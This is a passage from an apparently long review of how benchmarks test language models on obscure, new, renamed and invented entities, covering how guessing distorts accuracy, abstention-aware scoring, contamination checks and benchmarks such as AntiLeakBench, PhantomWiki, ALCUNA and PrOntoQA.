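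The models tested in CommonWhy are also mostly newer than those in CoLoTa and may have learned more facts about obscure people. This can't fully explain the difference, because Llama 3.3 is in both studies. With no worked examples in the prompt, its accuracy fell by 15 points on CoLoTa's questions and 42 points on CoLoTa's claims, compared with 4.2 points on CommonWhy.

The small gaps are good evidence that a moderate difference in popularity has little effect on this kind of question. They provide little evidence about the effect of a larger difference, such as that between a famous president and an obscure council member. The models had to answer from memory, so even the gaps that are probably real could come from missing facts, weaker reasoning or both.

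### How guessing distorts the comparison

The formula assumes that a model guesses whenever it lacks the facts. The testing firm Artificial Analysis has found with its AA-Omniscience benchmark that models differ greatly in how often they do this. The benchmark's original version has 6,000 difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). Models get no documents or search tools and are prompted to answer only if they are confident.

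Its "hallucination rate" measures guessing. A grading model sorts the responses into correct, partially correct, incorrect and not attempted, and

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

A rate of 50% therefore means that the model gave a wrong answer to half of the questions it failed to answer correctly, not to half of all questions. For the rest of those failures, it gave a partial answer or declined to answer.

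In October 2026 the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol.

Guessing habits can change without much change in knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose only modestly.

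Three hypothetical models show how this affects a comparison of famous and obscure entities. All three have the same knowledge and reasoning as in the first example, and know the facts for 90% of the questions about famous people and 30% of those about obscure people. They differ only in how often they guess when they don't know. The second and third rows use the guessing rates of GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon, which are only rough figures here because either model may guess at a different rate on yes/no questions.

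| Share of unknown questions guessed | Accuracy, famous → obscure | Fall in accuracy | Correct minus incorrect, famous → obscure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | .905 → .635 | .270 | .81 → .27 |
| 59% | .885 → .492 | .393 | .81 → .27 |
| 11% | .861 → .324 | .537 | .81 → .27 |

The model that most often answers "I don't know" has the lowest accuracy on obscure people and the largest drop in accuracy, so judged by accuracy alone, it would seem the worst at reasoning about them.

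Counting only the questions a model answers creates the opposite problem. On the obscure people, the most cautious of the three models would be right on 86% of the questions it answered, while the one that guesses 59% of the time would be right on 69%. The cautious model looks better because it skips questions it lacks the facts to answer.

Testers can't reliably identify the guesses from a model's wording either. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of the wrong answers expressed no doubt. Models hedged more often when they were wrong, but 40.2% of the unhedged answers were wrong. When a question left out who or what it was about and a model answered anyway, it stated an assumption or noted the missing context only 5.7% of the time.

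### How to score "I don't know"

Ordinary accuracy scoring counts "I don't know" as wrong, so a model can only gain by guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare this to an exam that encourages students to guess. They argue that this scoring helps explain why models keep stating falsehoods, and they want to change how existing benchmarks score answers rather than add more hallucination tests.

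AA-Omniscience gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a partial answer or none, and −1 for a wrong one, then scales the average to run from −100 to 100. Models rank differently on this score than on accuracy. On the results page for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, but its net score of 46 is below Gemini 4 Carbon's 54. Carbon answers only 58% of the questions correctly but seldom gives a wrong answer.

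The same scoring works well for yes/no questions. The last column of the table is identical for all three models because random guesses gain as many points as they lose. The net score still falls from .81 to .27 because the models have memorised fewer facts about the obscure people, though guessing no longer affects the comparison. But a model still gains a little from guessing if its guesses are right more than half the time.

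For random guesses to average zero points when a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer must lose *g* / (1 − *g*) points, where *g* is the chance that a guess is right. The penalty is therefore 1 point for a yes/no question and a quarter of a point for a question with five options.

A penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer cancels out the average gain from random guessing on yes/no questions, but it doesn't encourage a model to abstain when it is unsure. Answering raises the expected score whenever the model's confidence is above 50%. On a yes/no question, the model's confidence in one of the two answers is always at least 50%, so choosing that answer never lowers its expected score. A penalty of 3 points would make answering worthwhile only above 75%. The tester would also have to state the penalty in the prompt, since otherwise it couldn't affect the model's answers.

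A model that hardly answers anything can also rank well on net score. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that declined every question would score 0, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models in their original test. In practice, every model attempted at least 42% of the questions. Reporting the answer rate beside the net score would identify models that rarely answer.

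## Which entities count as unseen, and how this is checked

A tester can stop a model from relying on stored facts by asking about entities it has no facts about. There are four common ways to find or make such entities:

- An obscure real entity, such as the council member Liau Hiok-hian, appears in little text. It is a long-tail entity, which a model has probably met in training, if only a few times.
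- A new real entity, such as a company founded last month, is newer than the model's training data.
- A renamed entity is a real one under a made-up name. For example, a question could describe Mitterrand's career but call him Luc Vasseron. The name is new to the model, but the man is not.
- An invented entity, such as the president of a country that doesn't exist, has no real counterpart.

Only new and invented entities are unseen in the sense of being absent from the training data. A model is less likely to recall facts about obscure entities, but how much less likely depends on the model. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) therefore sorts real sports players, films, cities and songs into known and unknown separately for each model. The sorting is based on how many questions the model answers correctly about details such as a player's birthplace or a film's director.

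### Entities newer than the training data

Onoe, Zhang and colleagues, the group that made CREAK, built *Entity Cloze By Date* (2022), an early test based on new entities. They searched Wikidata for entities with a recorded beginning, such as a date of inception, announcement or discovery, and took the earliest date as the entity's origin. They then blanked out a few words in sentences from the entities' Wikipedia articles. One sentence says that mRNA vaccines do not affect or reprogram "DNA inside the cell", and the model has to predict the quoted words. The dataset has about 35,000 of these gaps for 2,106 entities that originated between 2017 and 2021.

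The researchers measured perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns a lower probability to the correct words for a gap in the text. They compared entities from 2020 and 2021, most of which were too new to appear in the training data of the three models tested, with popular entities of any age. Each arrow in the table points from the perplexity without the first sentence of the entity's Wikipedia article to the perplexity with that sentence placed before the gap.

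| Model | Popular entities | Entities from 2020–2021 |
|---|---|---|
| T5 | 13.0 → 11.0 | 19.4 → 13.6 |
| BART | 22.7 → 21.1 | 28.8 → 22.0 |
| GPT-Neo | 28.6 → 23.2 | 33.4 → 22.3 |

All three models did worse on the new entities, and adding a one-sentence definition removed most of the difference. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to come from missing information about the entities. However, the two groups contain different sentences, so Onoe and colleagues put more weight on how much the definition helps than on the gap between the groups. For T5, even the definition of a randomly chosen entity lowered perplexity on the new entities by 2.1, so some of its gain came from having any extra sentence.

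Choosing entities by date guarantees that they are unseen only if the dates are right. The dataset dates RNA vaccines to 2020, but scientists had been writing about them for decades. It also includes Gateway Arch National Park, which got that name in 2018, although the arch has stood in St. Louis since the 1960s. GPT-Neo's training data contained a copy of Wikipedia from March 2020, so some of the 2020 entities were not new to the model. The date when an entity enters Wikidata would be a worse guide, since editors can add a historical figure at any time.

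The dataset contains no people, because many years can pass between someone's birth and the time they become known. A newly elected mayor, for example, may have decades of earlier work in the training data. The omission is a serious gap for commonsense questions, which are often about people.

### New facts about old entities

Another approach is to look for facts that have changed. Wu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *AntiLeakBench*, do this automatically, using the start and end dates that Wikidata attaches to many facts:

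1. The program groups facts that share a subject and a relation, such as the teams Lionel Messi has played for, and sorts them by start date.
2. It looks for a change after the model's cutoff date, the point where its training data end. Messi's team changed from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami in July 2023. The program skips cases where the new value is the same as the old one, such as a player returning to his previous team.
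3. It finds a version of the relevant Wikipedia article from after the change and checks that the article's summary mentions both Messi and Inter Miami.
4. It fills in a question template, such as "What sports team is Lionel Andrés Messi a member of?", and supplies the article as evidence.

The program can also chain facts together, as in the question "Who coaches the team Messi plays for?" A tester can renew the benchmark by downloading the latest copy of Wikidata and running the program again. People who checked a sample found about 97% of the answers correct.

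Wu and colleagues tested 12 models on facts from before and after the models' training cutoffs, always with the relevant article in the prompt. Most models did worse on the later facts. In the multiple-choice version, Mistral-Nemo, an open model, chose the correct answer for 91.0% of the earlier facts and 85.5% of the later ones, while its share of outdated answers rose from 6.4% to 13.3%. Some models' performance began to fall on facts from before their stated cutoffs, perhaps because people were still writing about the latest events when the training data ended.

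The researchers conclude that stored facts had inflated the earlier scores. However, Mistral-Nemo's outdated choices rose by more than its correct ones fell, so its losses look like cases where an old stored fact overrode the article, rather than cases where it had no stored fact to help. Messi is so famous that a model has stored a great deal about him, including a former team that is now the wrong answer. A model asked about an unseen player would have no former team stored.

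News of a fact can also come out before the fact's start date. In June 2023, Messi announced that he would join Inter Miami, over a month before the start date in Wikidata. A model whose training data ended between the two dates could already have learned this "new" fact.

### Old knowledge in new text

Writing questions from the day's news is simpler, but news articles mostly contain facts that were already true before publication. For *OKBench*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 write multiple-choice questions from news articles less than 24 hours old, and instructed it to write questions that nobody could answer without the article. One of the resulting questions still asks in which year Pope Francis had part of a lung removed (1957), which was in the news only because he was in hospital. Another asks when the boxer George Foreman was born.

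The researchers tested models on 2,350 questions from 22 March 2025. Without the articles, the smallest models in three families scored between 27% and 31%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The largest models in the same families scored between 54% and 57%. A score of 57% is what a model would get if it knew the answers to about 43% of the questions and guessed blindly on the rest:

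.43 + .57 × .25 ≈ .57

Some of this success probably came from educated guesses. Two of the four birth dates offered for Foreman are in 2009 and 2011, which are clearly too late for a retired boxing champion. Other questions concern stories that had been running for months. When given the right article, most models with more than about three or four billion parameters scored at least 90%, so the questions were answerable and the low scores without the articles came from missing information.

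Wu and colleagues object to this kind of benchmark because nobody verifies that newly collected material contains new knowledge. Websites republish old exam questions and programming problems, for example. Their method avoids most of this problem by requiring a recorded change, but it only covers the kinds of facts that Wikidata records with dates.

### Renamed entities and recognition by description

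A model can still identify a renamed person from other details in the question. If a passage says that Luc Vasseron was president of France from 1981 to 1995, a model can work out that he is Mitterrand and use anything it has stored about him.

*ShadowBench* (Maharjan and Liu, 2026) measures how well models recognise an unnamed entity from a description. Each question describes a person or product from technology, tennis or acting, and the model has to choose which of several other facts is true of the same entity. For example, a description involving the Hyperloop, a transport scheme, points to Elon Musk, and the correct option concerns his company Neuralink.

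The researchers revised the questions twice to remove clues that made the answer easier to find. They replaced names and pronouns with "the subject", took the wrong options from people active within 25 years of the right one, and matched those people by gender. Before these changes, a model could rule out an option because it came from the wrong era or mentioned a women's tennis tour. The researchers also checked by hand that each description fitted only one entity.

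The famous entities came from the top tenth of a popularity ranking based on page views, references and article length. The niche ones came from the bottom tenth of articles that were long enough to use. The table gives accuracy without the name. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, answered both directly and after writing out its reasoning, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 always reasoned first.

| Entities | Qwen3-8B, direct | Qwen3-8B, reasoning | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
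|---|---|---|---|
| Technology, famous | 56% | 62% | 96% |
| Technology, niche | 50% | 57% | 81% |
| Tennis, famous | 42% | 48% | 88% |
| Tennis, niche | 47% | 54% | 79% |
| Actors, famous | 40% | 44% | 99% |
| Actors, niche | 33% | 41% | 62% |

Maharjan and Liu stress how much models lose when the name is missing. GPT-5.4 scored about 21 points lower on niche actors without their names. The results for famous actors matter more to anyone who wants to disguise an entity, because Claude recognised these actors so reliably from descriptions that hiding their names made almost no difference.

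Reasoning improved Qwen's accuracy by 4 to 8 points in every row. When the researchers read its reasoning, they found that it often worked out the hidden name first and then recalled facts about that person. They then took 50 questions that Qwen had answered correctly and asked them again, telling it not to mention the name while reasoning. Its accuracy fell from 100% to 63%. This suggests that the name was useful, but some of the fall could have other causes, since a few of the original answers were probably lucky and an unusual instruction can disrupt reasoning in other ways. The researchers don't report how Qwen did on the same questions under a different restriction.

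Fame made recognition easier for Claude in all three fields, but Qwen did better on niche tennis players than on champions. Maharjan and Liu suggest that champions are easy to confuse because they have won many of the same tournaments.

Recognition is easier in ShadowBench than in many renamed questions, because its descriptions are chosen to identify one person. A question that mentions only that someone was a council member reveals much less about who that person is. But a model cannot answer a question about two presidents without the dates and offices that identify them.

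The alternative is to change the facts as well as the name. If Luc Vasseron governed an unnamed country from 1962 to 1970, recognising Mitterrand's career in the story would no longer help. Such edits are hard to keep consistent. *PhantomWiki* (Gong, Stankevičiūtė and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of moving Mozart's birth to 2025, which would also require removing the statement in Beethoven's article that the two might have met in 1787. SeedRG, described earlier, changes both names and facts, then filters out questions that a model can answer without the documents.

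### Invented people and invented worlds

Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) introduced the benchmark FictionalHot in *ReSeek*. They sampled a tenth of the questions in seven existing benchmarks, including HotpotQA and PopQA, and used GPT-5 to rewrite each one around a fictional entity, so that Taylor Swift became Lila Starling. GPT-5 also wrote an encyclopedia-style article about each new entity. The article contained an invented fact, such as an album release in 2007, which became the correct answer. The researchers then added these articles to a 2018 copy of Wikipedia for models to search.

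A starling is a bird, like a swift, so the new name is still a clue to the old one. But the answer has also changed, so a model that linked the name to Taylor Swift and answered from her real albums would normally get the question wrong.

Without searching, Qwen2.5-7B answered 40.8% of TriviaQA questions correctly but only 0.1% of FictionalHot questions, which is strong evidence that it had no stored answers to the latter. The results with search are harder to interpret. The best search agent, built on the same model, reached 64.0% on TriviaQA and 6.1% on FictionalHot. A version with three billion parameters did almost as well on FictionalHot, at 5.9%, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that the test measures reasoning separately from stored knowledge.

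Scores this low could equally mean that almost nothing worked for either model. The search may have failed to find the right articles among millions of others, or GPT-5 may have written articles that don't quite answer the questions. The scoring is also strict, because an answer must match the expected wording apart from details like capital letters and punctuation. Under a similar rule in AntiLeakBench, Llama 3.1 8B scored 19% on the simplest questions, but 66% on a measure that gives credit for overlapping words. Testing the models with the right article in the prompt would help separate these explanations.

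PhantomWiki doesn't start from real questions at all. It generates a new fictional world whenever someone wants to run a test:

1. A program builds family trees and then makes people friends at random.
2. It gives each person a name, a date of birth that fits the family tree, one of over 300 jobs and one of over 600 hobbies.
3. It writes a short article about each person from fixed templates, with sentences like "The hobby of David is birdwatching."
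4. It combines question templates into questions of varying length. A short one asks for the name of David's friend, and a longer one asks for the nephew of a friend of David's brother.
5. A logic program works out every correct answer from the recorded facts.

Gong and colleagues used templates and a logic program, so the articles and answers always agree. They did not use a language model to write the articles because their trials with one produced factual errors.

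Among 50 people there are 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs who may or may not be friends. This allows 2¹²²⁵ possible worlds, each with a different friendship network. That number has 369 digits, so nobody could train a model on all of them.

The questions require a little everyday knowledge, such as that a nephew can be a sibling's son, because the articles list only immediate relatives. They are still difficult. When the researchers put all the articles about a 50-person world into the prompt and asked for step-by-step reasoning, four models from 2024 and early 2025 scored between 35% and 52% on a measure that penalises both missing and wrong names. With 500 people, they scored between 20% and 41%. PhantomWiki has no matching questions about real people, so it can't show how much of the difficulty comes from unfamiliar names. Long prompts and long chains of relatives could account for all of it.

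ALCUNA, which the next section covers, also uses invented entities, while SynthWorlds and MemoReason, covered after that, compare them with familiar ones.

### Checking whether an entity is really new

The most direct check is to count how often a name occurs in the training data. Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026), in *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, could do this because they studied the Pythia models, whose training data, The Pile, is public and searchable. They had a language model replace real names with invented ones of a similar background, so an Australian cyclist got another Australian-sounding name. For each of eight relations, such as a person's birthplace or a company's headquarters, they looked up 1,000 names, half real and half invented. Depending on the relation, the median count was between 0 and 2 for the invented names and between 112 and 1,989 for the real ones.

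The median doesn't show how common the most frequent names are, since up to half of the invented names could occur more often than that. The researchers also checked only a sample of the names, because they had invented several for each real one. Testers who need every entity to be new would have to check them all.

The count depends heavily on which text is searched. In the Pile's much smaller validation set, the median count for real names was only between 0 and 2. Someone who searched only that set might conclude that these real people and companies were unseen. People without access to a model's private training data can make the same mistake when they search a public collection instead.

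Invented names can also match real ones by accident. In the sample from The Pile, this happened most often with people's names. Such a match may be harmless, as when an invented cyclist shares a name with a dentist whom a local newspaper mentioned twice. It matters more if the real person is well known or has the same profession. PhantomWiki draws on about 15 million full names, and if many of them are ordinary, some will belong to real people. A name can also have a count of zero even though the person appears in the text under another spelling, a nickname or only a surname. Counting names also cannot detect a renamed person whom the model recognises from the facts.

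Srinivas and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's internal activity whether a name was real or invented. It worked well for the larger models. It worked least well for people's places of birth and death, where invented names had turned up most often in The Pile, so accidental matches may have affected the results. The classifier could be another check on novelty, although it may partly be detecting differences in how the two sets of names look.

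Anyone can run a web search, and it can catch an obvious clash, such as the real band called The Echoes in the earlier trial by Liu and colleagues. But today's web differs from a model's training data, so a search may miss books and deleted pages that were in the data and find pages that appeared after the data was collected. Searching for the invented facts along with the name also helps, because a match on both is much more worrying than a match on the name alone.

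Names made up by language models need particular care, because models tend to reuse the same ones. GPT-4o wrote the FICTIONALQA dataset, whose invented people include Lila Sorvino and Dr. Lila Harrington, and GPT-5 independently came up with Lila Starling for FictionalHot. The name Lila may well be common in other AI-written stories too.

A tester can also ask the model about the entity without giving it any evidence, which works for closed models too. A correct answer may be a lucky guess, and a wrong answer doesn't prove that the entity is new to the model, which may recognise it only when it sees the full passage. The result also applies only to the model and the kind of question tested. For FICTIONALQA, Kirchenbauer and colleagues had GPT-4o answer each question with and without the source document, and their experiments used only the questions that GPT-4o could not answer without the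 document. On four-option multiple-choice versions of these questions, Llama 3.1 8B still got about 31% right before it had seen any of the documents, compared with 25% for blind guessing. Some of the wrong options were easy to eliminate, such as "Western and Eastern" as a person's name.

### Why published inventions do not stay unseen

Once a published benchmark enters a model's training data, the model can memorise anything in the benchmark's documents about Lila Starling, just as it can memorise facts about Taylor Swift.

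Kirchenbauer and colleagues showed how this can happen when they continued training Llama 3.1 8B on a mixture of ordinary web text and fictional documents. The model's accuracy on questions about the events in those documents rose from 31.9% to 45.3%, although the questions themselves were not in the training data.

Accuracy also rose from 30.5% to 43.4% on questions about other fictional events, whose documents the researchers had kept out of the training. This gain of 12.9 points was nearly as large as the 13.4-point gain for events in the model's training documents. Almost all of the improvement therefore came from something the two groups share, such as the style of the documents and the kinds of answers GPT-4o tends to write. Part of the improvement may come from the flawed multiple-choice options. "Western and Eastern" was an option in almost a third of the questions, and the model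 learned to stop choosing it in many of them.

Fictional documents made up 5% of the training text in this experiment, far more than one benchmark would contribute to a commercial model. The researchers leave open whether the effect would persist at a realistic scale. Still, the result suggests that if an old set of invented entities is replaced with new ones from the same program, the new set may be easier than the old one was at first.

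### Regeneration and private test sets

Publishing the program that generates the questions, instead of a fixed set of questions, lets testers create new entities for each test. Gong and colleagues, who recommend this, can generate a PhantomWiki world of 10,000 people in about 20 seconds. They argue that the method resists contamination but leave an experimental test of this to future work. *SHELF* (2026), which presents a benchmark of artificial library records, warns that artificial data protect against contamination less than people assume. It relies only on timing. Its records are newer than the models it tests, and its program can produce more after the next model's training cutoff.

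A model may have trained on a test's question format even when the test's facts are new. *PhantomEnvironments* (2026) uses PhantomWiki worlds to train search agents on questions like "Who is the sister of the friend of Alice's parent?" Such an agent would have no stored facts about the people in a newly generated world, but it would have practised this exact task a lot. A high score would then be weak evidence of how it handles unfamiliar people in other settings.

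Regeneration also makes scores harder to compare, because two worlds can differ in difficulty. Gong and colleagues averaged most of their results over three worlds for this reason, but some of the averages still had standard errors of two or three points. Li and colleagues give each OKBench dataset a signature that records the date, the model that wrote the questions, its settings and a random code, and they ask people to share the dataset they used. The fictional corpus in *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) can be regenerated exactly from a fixed seed, the number that starts a random generator. Both practices let others repeat a test, but they also make that version public, so a later model could train on it.

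A private test set avoids the problem of comparison because every model gets the same questions. But outsiders can't check the questions for errors and have to trust whoever holds them. Testing a model that runs on a company's computers also means sending the questions to that company. And if the questions are about famous people, keeping them private doesn't stop a model from using facts it has memorised about those people.

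The two approaches work well together. A tester can publish the program that makes the entities, keep the seed secret until every model has taken the same test, and then release the seed so others can check the questions. Models trained after the release would need a new seed. Testers can't generate new real entities on demand in this way. They have to wait for them to appear, and each later cutoff date makes some of them useless.

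| Kind of entity | What it guarantees | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Obscure real entity | Little text about it, so the model is less likely to recall the facts | The entity is probably in the training data, and what a model knows varies from model to model |
| New real entity | No text about it in the training data, if its date of origin and the model's cutoff are both right | Dates can be wrong, people are hard to date, new names can hide old things, and later models will have seen it |
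| Renamed entity | The model can't look up stored facts by the real name | The model may recognise the entity from the remaining facts, especially if it is famous, and changed facts can contradict each other |
| Invented entity | No stored facts about it before publication, apart from accidental matches | Names can match real people, the documents may be faulty or formulaic, and models can learn both the facts and the format once they are public |

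## Applying common sense to invented entities

Commonsense questions about invented people are hard to write because the model must have no stored facts about the person, but answering must still require knowledge of how people, jobs and hospitals ordinarily work. If the tester invents the rules along with the person, the question becomes a logic puzzle. PhantomWiki largely avoids this problem because its questions about relatives, jobs and hobbies need little everyday knowledge.

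### Entity-specific and general knowledge

Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025), in *SYNTHWORLDS*, classify knowledge as entity-specific if it is tied to a named entity, like the dates of Obama's presidency, and as general otherwise. General knowledge includes arithmetic, physical laws, what an election is, the fact that hospitals have doctors, and the rule that nobody can meet a person who has died. In practice, they count something as a named entity if people normally write it with a capital letter.

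Some cases are hard to classify. Guessing an invented person's nationality from their surname relies on general knowledge about names, but the guess is about one particular person. Gu and colleagues also keep renamed places consistent, so when Toronto becomes Metrovale, the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale. A model can infer from the name alone that this is a university and probably which city it is in.

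Species names make it even harder to separate entity-specific knowledge from common sense. Two organisms in the ALCUNA benchmark are called *Agabus ajax* and *Sorghum versinatum*. Agabus is a real genus of water beetles and sorghum is a grass, so the names alone suggest a pond and a field. Knowledge about Agabus would count as entity-specific because the name is capitalised, but it is knowledge about a kind of animal, much like knowledge about penguins. Similarly, the fact that Germans can visit the UK without a visa is tied to two named countries, but many people would treat it as ordinary background knowledge.

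A tester can't remove all such hints, because a model can apply facts about universities to an invented entity only if some hint identifies it as a university. But the tester can make sure that the hints don't reveal the answer.

### How ALCUNA invents an organism

An early benchmark of this kind is ALCUNA, which Yin, Huang and Wan (2023), in *ALCUNA*, built from the Encyclopedia of Life, an online database of about 2.4 million species and other biological groups. Their procedure, KnowGen, picks a real organism as the parent and treats the other members of its biological group as the parent's siblings. It then makes a new organism in four ways:

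- **Heredity:** the new organism keeps some of the parent's properties.
- **Variation:** it gets changed versions of others. KnowGen adds random noise to numbers, copies other values from a sibling, and replaces a related organism, such as a predator, with one of that organism's own siblings.
- **Dropout:** it loses some of the parent's properties.
- **Extension:** it gains some properties from the siblings.

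In the main example, the new animal is the Alcuna, its parent is the alpaca, and the vicuna is a sibling. The Alcuna inherits the alpaca's diet but not its life span, and gains a date of first appearance from the vicuna. Its predator is the jaguar instead of the cougar, which eats alpacas.

The Alcuna's body mass also differs from the alpaca's 60 kg. For a number *v*, KnowGen uses

new value = *v* + noise, where the noise follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and spread *v*/10

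If the spread is the standard deviation, about two-thirds of animals made from a 60 kg parent would weigh between 54 and 66 kg. The new animal is therefore believable, but a model that answers with the alpaca's weight is wrong.

The name joins pieces of the relatives' names, here "Al" from alpaca and "cuna" from vicuna. Yin and colleagues built names this way to imitate biologists, who often give a new species part of a relative's name.

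### ALCUNA's three types of question

The model sees a list of the new organism's properties and then answers one of three types of question:

- **Understanding** questions ask for a property in the list, such as what the Alcuna eats.
- **Differentiation** questions ask about properties that KnowGen varied or dropped. A model that gives the alpaca's weight or life span has confused the two animals.
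- **Association** questions link the new facts to facts the model already knows. One asks which organism competes with the Alcuna's natural enemy. The list says that jaguars eat Alcunas, and the model has to recall that jaguars compete with maned wolves.

The benchmark has 84,351 questions about 3,554 organisms. The paper's main text lists 11,316 understanding questions, 27,186 differentiation questions and 15,353 association questions, which add up to only 53,855. The 27,186 is probably a mistake, because a more detailed breakdown in the appendix lists 57,682 differentiation questions, which brings the total to 84,351.

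Models can fail an association question because they lack a fact, such as what jaguars compete with. Yin and colleagues therefore tested each model on the real facts first. They kept only organisms for which the models did well on questions about the parents, and chains for which the models got every link right. This left 57,413 questions.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the prompt included a few example questions with answers but no reasoning. Alpaca and Vicuna are language models. In the last column, the prompt also included facts about the other organisms in the chain, such as the jaguar. Yin and colleagues left ChatGPT out of this follow-up because of the cost.

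| Model | Understanding | Differentiation | Association | Association, with all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 75.4 | 64.2 | 41.5 | – |
| Alpaca-7B | 33.8 | 39.0 | 27.6 | 29.2 |
| Vicuna-13B | 41.2 | 46.8 | 30.1 | 33.3 |
| ChatGLM-6B | 48.0 | 41.4 | 27.5 | 44.4 |

Association was the hardest question type for all four models. These questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%, and the three smaller models scored little more. If ChatGPT guessed whenever it couldn't work out the answer, it worked out only about 22% of the answers. Writing out its reasoning raised its scores on the other two types to 82.2% and 75.0%, but its association score fell to 37.9%. Scores for different types are not strictly comparable because the formats differ, with most differentiation questions being yes/no.

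Yin and colleagues conclude that the main problem is connecting new knowledge to old, not just weak reasoning. They say that every model improved greatly when the prompt supplied the facts about the other organisms. ChatGLM did gain 17 points, but Alpaca gained less than 2 and Vicuna about 3, and both still scored close to chance. These two models had trouble even when they didn't need to recall anything, so weak reasoning explains their results at least as well.

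There is better evidence that models confuse new organisms with familiar ones. When the researchers added the parent organism's properties to the prompt, Vicuna's differentiation score fell from 46.8% to 35.0% and ChatGLM's from 41.4% to 24.7%. Adding an unrelated organism lowered the scores less, to 37.2% and 35.0%. For Alpaca, it made no difference which organism they added. On the project's web page, Yin and colleagues attribute the failures to the models' bias towards what they learned in training. That explanation fits the confusion with parents better than it fits the near-chance association scores.

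ALCUNA also tests common sense only loosely. Its association questions combine a new fact with a specialist one, such as what jaguars compete with, which few people know. It has no question type designed around everyday rules, such as the rule that a larger animal usually needs more food.

### Made-up kinds

Two slightly older tests name categories with nonsense words and measure whether a model can apply a category's property to one of its members.

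Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, introduced PrOntoQA, which states every rule the model needs. A question might say that every wumpus is a tumpus, that every tumpus is bright, and that Max is a wumpus, and then ask whether Max is bright. Each step uses the same rule of logic:

(everything that is *f* is also *g*) and (*a* is *f*) ⇒ *a* is *g*

One study tested several of OpenAI's GPT-3 models on questions requiring one, three or five reasoning steps. Only the best model, text-davinci-002, did better than chance. On five-step questions with nonsense words, about 93% of its steps were valid. Its errors usually began with a valid but unhelpful step, such as working out that a cat is a mammal when the question was whether it eats plants. The model could apply rules to made-up kinds but was bad at choosing which rule to apply.

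Misra, Rayz and Ettinger (2022), in *COMPS*, leave the property unstated, which is closer to a commonsense test. They give a model the premise that a wug is a robin and measure the probability it assigns to the continuation "Therefore, a wug can fly". They then replace "robin" with "penguin". The model is correct if it assigns the continuation a higher probability with "robin" than with "penguin", so random guessing would score 50%.

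Across 22 models, average accuracy was 68.9%. Misra and colleagues then added a second made-up animal as a distraction, so that a wug was a robin and a dax was a penguin, and compared "a wug can fly" with "a dax can fly". Accuracy fell to 59.2% when the penguin came first and to 47.2% when it came second, just before the conclusion.

Even the 68.9% partly reflects luck or loose association. When a model wrongly gave "can fly" a higher probability for penguins than for robins, it still got the matching wug question right 41.3% of the time, which it can't have done by applying correct knowledge about robins to the wug.

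The word "wug" could also be a hint, since it comes from a well-known language test for children and pictures of wugs look like birds. Misra and colleagues repeated their test with randomly generated words. The models made the same choice as with "wug" about 80% of the time, and the overall results were similar.

### What newer models can do

The original PrOntoQA questions are now easy for models. In *Prove What You Can*, Canoğlu and Qara (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5 Nano and Grok 4.3, on 200 of them. With short written reasoning, the models averaged 99.5%. When they gave only an answer, four scored 100% and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 76%. The questions have been public since 2022, so some of this success may come from exposure to them during training. The same models averaged 65.0% with written reasoning on ProverQA, where questions require six to nine steps and "uncertain"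 is a third possible answer.

Longer chains of made-up rules are also difficult. Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, wrote rules such as "If someone is appddi, then they are moeodf" and asked models for the next step in a proof. They measured difficulty by lookahead, the number of steps ahead a model must search to tell the right path from the wrong ones. The accuracy of DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3 began to collapse somewhere between lookaheads of 10 and 64. With two possible next steps, it fell to about 50%, the same as guessing.

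Training can raise this limit considerably. In *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit*, Huang, Nickell and colleagues (2026) trained a small model (0.6 billion parameters) on gradually harder puzzles of this type, and it reached 98% on lookaheads of up to 256. As with PhantomWiki, a high score may therefore come from practice with the format.

Everyday rules have exceptions, unlike the rules in these puzzles. In *DERELAB*, Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) test how models handle these exceptions, using invented things such as a Zibber, a kind of tool. They give a model rules about what is generally true, ask whether the thing has some property, and then reveal one new fact at a time, repeating the question after each. Some of the new facts are exceptions that should change the answer.

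GPT-5.1 scored 93.0% and 96.6% on two sets of easy questions about inheriting properties from a broader kind, and 70.5% and 80.3% on the hard versions. It did worse with chains of general rules, scoring 64.3% on the easy set and 55.1% on the hard one. When it had answered "yes" in these chains and a new fact then overturned the conclusion, it gave the correct new answer only 3.5% of the time. A model that changed its answer to "unknown" when the answer key listed "no" would also be marked wrong, which seems harsh if it has been told only that a general rule doesn't apply.

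Without extended reasoning, Qwen3-32B was 67 percentage points more accurate when a new fact supported its earlier answer than when the fact defeated it. Extended reasoning reduced this gap to about 1 point. GPT-5 Mini, also a reasoning model, still had a 67-point gap. It recognised 95.4% of the defeating facts as weakening the conclusion, but gave the correct new answer to only 20.3% of the questions that followed them.

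### When invented facts contradict everyday expectations

Suppose a tester invents Edda Korrin, a surgeon in the country of Velmar, and asks whether her job includes stitching wounds. The everyday answer is yes. In another version, the text adds that surgeons in Velmar only give advice and barbers do all the cutting and stitching, so the answer is no.

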